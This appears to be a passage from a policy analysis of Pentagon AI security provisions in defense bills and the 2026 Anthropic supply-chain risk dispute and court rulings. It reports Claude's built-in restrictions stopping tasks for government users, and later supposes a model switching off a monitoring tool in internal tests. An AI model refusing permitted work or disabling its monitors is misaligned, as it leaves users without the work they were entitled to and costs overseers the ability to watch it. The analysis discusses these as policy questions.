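| 1625 | Private data centers on military bases | A plan by January 2028, after a study of physical security and staff vetting |
| 1626 | Grants for outside CMMC assessments | Up to $100,000 per company and $50 million in total |
| 1636 | Using AI to find and repair software flaws | A strategy for faster repairs |
| 1642 | AI agents used by the Pentagon | Security standards for software that acts on its own |
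| 1655 | Secure AI data centers | Prototypes that might test stronger protection for weights |

The data center plan could restore some of the security terms that President Trump dropped from the government's rules for leasing land. It would set consistent terms for negotiations with companies and examine their records of cyberattacks. But the study's list of subjects does not mention model weights, so the Pentagon would have to add them.

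To qualify for a CMMC grant, a company must hold or be seeking work that requires an outside Level 2 assessment. The Pentagon suspended the assessment requirement a month after the committee approved its draft, so few companies will qualify unless the Pentagon restores it or Congress changes the eligibility rule.

The Senate Armed Services Committee also wanted a central repository for incidents involving autonomous weapons and the military's AI. The repository would record failures in the Pentagon's own use of AI, while Section 1634 concerns contractors. Connecting the repository's records to contractors' reports could help officials tell whether a strange failure on a military network began with a break-in at the developer.

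The negotiated text includes a smaller measure on data. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains a pilot program for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. Such tools typically find sensitive files and check who can open them.

Senators have also considered helping developers warn each other. An amendment in the Congressional Record would add to the Senate bill a section on collaboration against "adversarial threats and AI security risks". Its definition of the antitrust laws comes from the 2015 act on sharing information about cyber threats, which suggests that its sponsor wanted to give competitors more legal protection when they exchange warnings. This protection would complement a reporting duty, because a developer under attack could alert its competitors directly instead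 of waiting for the Pentagon to do so.

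## The Pentagon's frontier AI contracts and its dispute with Anthropic

Section 1513 and the Banks-Gillibrand bill both rely on AI developers wanting the Pentagon's business enough to accept security duties in return. A dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 tested that assumption. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company to drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. When it refused, he excluded it with a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. The dispute is the best evidence so far of how much pressure the Pentagon can put on a frontier AI developer, and of how officials can use a security power for other purposes, although it was not about how well Anthropic guards its model weights.

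### What is public about the agreements

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed "other transaction" agreements for prototypes. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's award, it committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the maximum. It does not appear to have published how much it has since paid any of the four companies.

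The texts of the agreements don't appear to be public either. DFARS clauses generally don't apply to other transaction agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether these developers must report even a theft of defense information.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. Court records also show that Claude has the Pentagon's approval for the most sensitive unclassified work. Since March 2025 the military has used special versions, called Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version's security and behavior before it is used. Anthropic cannot see what military users type, and cannot change a model or switch it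 off after delivery.

These arrangements protect the government's records and networks. The court's account describes no requirement that Anthropic protect the copies of Claude on its own training clusters. A facility clearance imposes duties, but they concern classified information and the places where a company keeps it.

In May 2026, after excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. The texts of these agreements also appear to be unpublished, so it is unclear whether anyone must protect the developers' original weights and, if so, who. The agreements probably include "any lawful use" language, which Hegseth had ordered officials in January to put into every Pentagon contract for AI services. His order is an example of the second of Tillipman's three routes, a change in purchasing terms by the executive branch.

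### How much leverage the money gives

Even if a developer received the full $200 million in a single year, it would be a small part of the company's revenue:

| Developer | Annual revenue | $200 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Google (through its parent, Alphabet) | Just over $400 billion in 2025 | 0.05 percent |
| Anthropic | $14 billion, at the rate it announced in February 2026 | 1.4 percent |
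| OpenAI | About $13 billion in 2025, according to press reports | 1.5 percent |

These revenues have probably grown since, making the shares even smaller. xAI earned far less than the other three in 2025, so the same contract would have mattered more to it.

The sum is also small compared with the cost of strong security. Suppose half of the $200 million would be profit. A developer could then accept an outside audit that costs a few million dollars a year and still make money. But it would lose money if the security terms delayed one 100-megawatt data center by a year, which would cost more than $500 million. At SL5, where facilities could cost tens of billions of dollars, the whole contract would cover at most 1 percent of the cost.

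Exclusion is a much stronger threat because it also affects sales to other companies. Anthropic told the California court that a full ban on business with agencies and defense contractors could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means $2 billion, the loss would be ten times the contract's ceiling. At the same profit margin, a developer would pay up to $1 billion to avoid it, enough to cover the year's delay. The revenue estimate is Anthropic's own, made in a lawsuit, and assumes the broadest version of the ban. The three appeals judges who later decided the case saw less financial risk. When they refused to suspend the designation in April, they wrote of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

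Some of the damage came from customers' fear. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model for its non-defense work for the Food and Drug Administration. Government lawyers said in court that one of the two designations was fairly narrow. They said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, and even to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Yet after the appeals ruling in September, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, a step that may go further than the law requires, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

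Clearances and classified work also give the Pentagon leverage, because a developer that loses its place on classified networks loses demanding users and the prestige of serving them. Vetting a newcomer to replace it might take 18 months, so the Pentagon can credibly threaten a supplier only if it already has other cleared suppliers, and by early 2026 it had several.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

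In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which had been in its military usage policy from the start.

Anthropic did not think Claude was reliable enough to select and attack targets without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote existing law, so a use could be lawful and still be dangerous. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

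Hegseth held that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how the military fights, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Pentagon officials also had practical worries. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) from Bot Mutiny, a small news site that follows AI disputes. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the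 company did not object to that use.

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger and the second treats it as essential to national security.

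Amodei publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with the company. Civilian agencies followed within days; the General Services Administration, for example, removed Claude from USAi.

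The formal paperwork came later. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9.

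| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products more widely |
| Court | Federal district court in California | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
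| Ruling | Designation set aside, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld 2-1, September 25, 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. She cited Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and Michael's memorandum, which said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was "increasingly hostile" in the press. The government replied that it would have made the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this, because the two limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for secret work.

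Judge Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, that the government should have heard the company first, and that Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She ruled against most of the civilian agencies that had stopped using Claude on Trump's instruction, but agreed that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

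Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential product.

A month later, the appeals court accepted a similar argument. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, as Bot Mutiny reported, but considered the 2018 law broader. The majority also excused the late notice. Anthropic had since answered the Pentagon's evidence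 and lost a request for reconsideration on June 3, so the court thought an earlier hearing would have made no difference.

The two courts disagreed most about the Pentagon's motive, and the government's own filings do not settle the question. Hegseth's ultimatum implied that Anthropic could avoid the designation by signing. But the government later told Lin that it worried Anthropic might secretly alter a model "regardless" of the Pentagon's contractual rights. If that was its concern, signing would not have removed the risk, so Anthropic's refusal cannot fully explain the exclusion.

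On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that an American supplier now gets less procedural protection than a suspected foreign terrorist organization. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it probably would. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

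### A developer's control over its own model as a security risk

The most important part of the appeals ruling for other developers is its reading of "manipulate". The majority took the word to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, with no bad motive required. It did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority took "deny" to mean declining to allow. On this reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests manipulates the product to deny its function.

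The D.C. Circuit noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. One case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Anthropic said the models it delivers have no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version in training, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber".

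The majority is right about the technology. A delivered model doesn't change, but the military will want newer models, and nobody can fully inspect what those models learned in training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The Pentagon tests each version, but a test can miss a behavior that appears only in rare conditions.

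However, the same is true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model, and said the difference was trust. If the risk lies in a developer's control over its own model, every frontier AI developer poses it, and the defense secretary can choose which of them to exclude. The law does require the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", but this is a weak limit if courts defer to the secretary, as the majority did when it accepted that a clean break would be quicker and more certain than examining each contractor's use of Claude.

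Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the same sentence show that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers.

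Some critics share the Pentagon's concern but object to its response. An early analysis in Lawfare, a national security law publication, agreed that Claude raised concerns about the supplier's reliability but found that the designation went beyond what the law allows. The Pentagon had the ordinary remedy of ending the agreement and buying from someone else.

### Whether the threat of exclusion produces compliance

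Other developers have mostly accepted the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The eight agreements for classified networks followed in May. Some of these companies may have been happy to allow all lawful uses anyway, so we cannot tell how many signed because they feared being treated as Anthropic was.

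Anthropic did not give in, even though it believed billions of dollars were at stake. A developer will probably resist longest over a principle it considers part of its identity. Security terms are easier to accept, because no developer treats weak protection of its weights as a principle. The threat that failed to change Anthropic's usage policy might therefore work quite well for a security demand, such as limits on outgoing data.

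The company also kept cooperating with the government in other areas. In April it briefed officials on Mythos before releasing it and gave government partners access. Lin's order cites news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. This was good for cyber defense but hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to supply the Pentagon.

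There is less evidence on whether the dispute has made developers more secretive. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI two months after the designation, which is evidence against a general decline in sharing. But a company can sign an agreement and still become more careful about what it tells officials. Thirty-eight people who work on AI warned the California court that the government's actions would discourage open debate among those who understand the technology best.

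They have a point, because much of the case against Anthropic came from what the company had openly said. The appeals court cited Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude and its executives' descriptions of how they train the model's values. In his memorandum, Michael held the executive's question to the contractor against the company. A developer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to write less down and ask fewer questions about how the military uses its product.

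This would be a serious problem for the incident reports that Banks and Gillibrand want. If a contractor reported that its model had switched off a monitoring tool during internal tests, the report would be evidence, on the majority's reading, that someone could "otherwise manipulate" the product, since the developer trained the model. Protection for companies that report on time would therefore have to cover designations as well as contract terminations.

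### Using the same power against weak security

Neither designation rested on a finding that Anthropic's weights were easy to steal. An official could exclude a developer with excellent security because it refused a contract term, and keep buying from one with poor security that accepted every term. Other customers can therefore learn little about a supplier's security from a designation.

The 2018 law could still support real security demands. Its phrase "any person" includes a foreign spy who breaks into a developer's training cluster. If that spy could alter the next version of a model before the Pentagon received it, the risk would be much closer to what Congress had in mind than a dispute over usage terms is. Merely copying the model's weights is harder to fit under the law's definition, which requires a risk that someone will interfere with the product or spy on its use. The Pentagon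 would have to argue that a thief could use the stolen weights to plan such an attack.

In such a case, officials should first try milder measures. They could pause new orders, or refuse to install new versions until an outside team had tested the developer's network. If the developer fixed the weakness, the Pentagon would get a safer supplier and could keep using the product. Lin found nothing in the government's record about which milder measures the government had considered for Anthropic.

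When the Pentagon excludes a developer, it can also no longer use contracts to impose requirements on that developer, which matters more for preventing theft than for usage terms. While Anthropic has no agreement with the Pentagon, it would probably fall outside any rule under Section 1513 and the reporting duty in the Banks-Gillibrand bill. Yet it still has some of the world's most capable models, and foreign intelligence services want their weights whether or not the Pentagon uses them.

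### The termination provision in Memorandum 11

On June 3, Hegseth refused to reconsider Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The government told the appeals court of his refusal that same week, according to Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*. On June 5, Trump signed Memorandum 11, which orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

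Agencies could already end most procurement contracts for their own convenience, so the provision adds little legal power. Its main effect is that officials are now expected to justify keeping a difficult supplier, whereas before they had to justify dropping one. The provision is milder than a designation in one respect, because ending a contract does not require declaring the company a danger to national security and so does less harm to its other sales.

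The word "repeatedly" gives a company some room for a first disagreement. But the provision depends on the memorandum's policies, which are clearer about access than about security. One policy is to give national security staff access to advanced models, so a developer that keeps refusing certain uses could plausibly be acting against it. The memorandum's help against theft is for "willing" companies, so a developer that turned down every offer to vet its staff or test its defenses would hardly be violating that policy.

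An agency could correct this imbalance by writing contracts that let it terminate for repeated security failures, defined in terms an auditor could apply.
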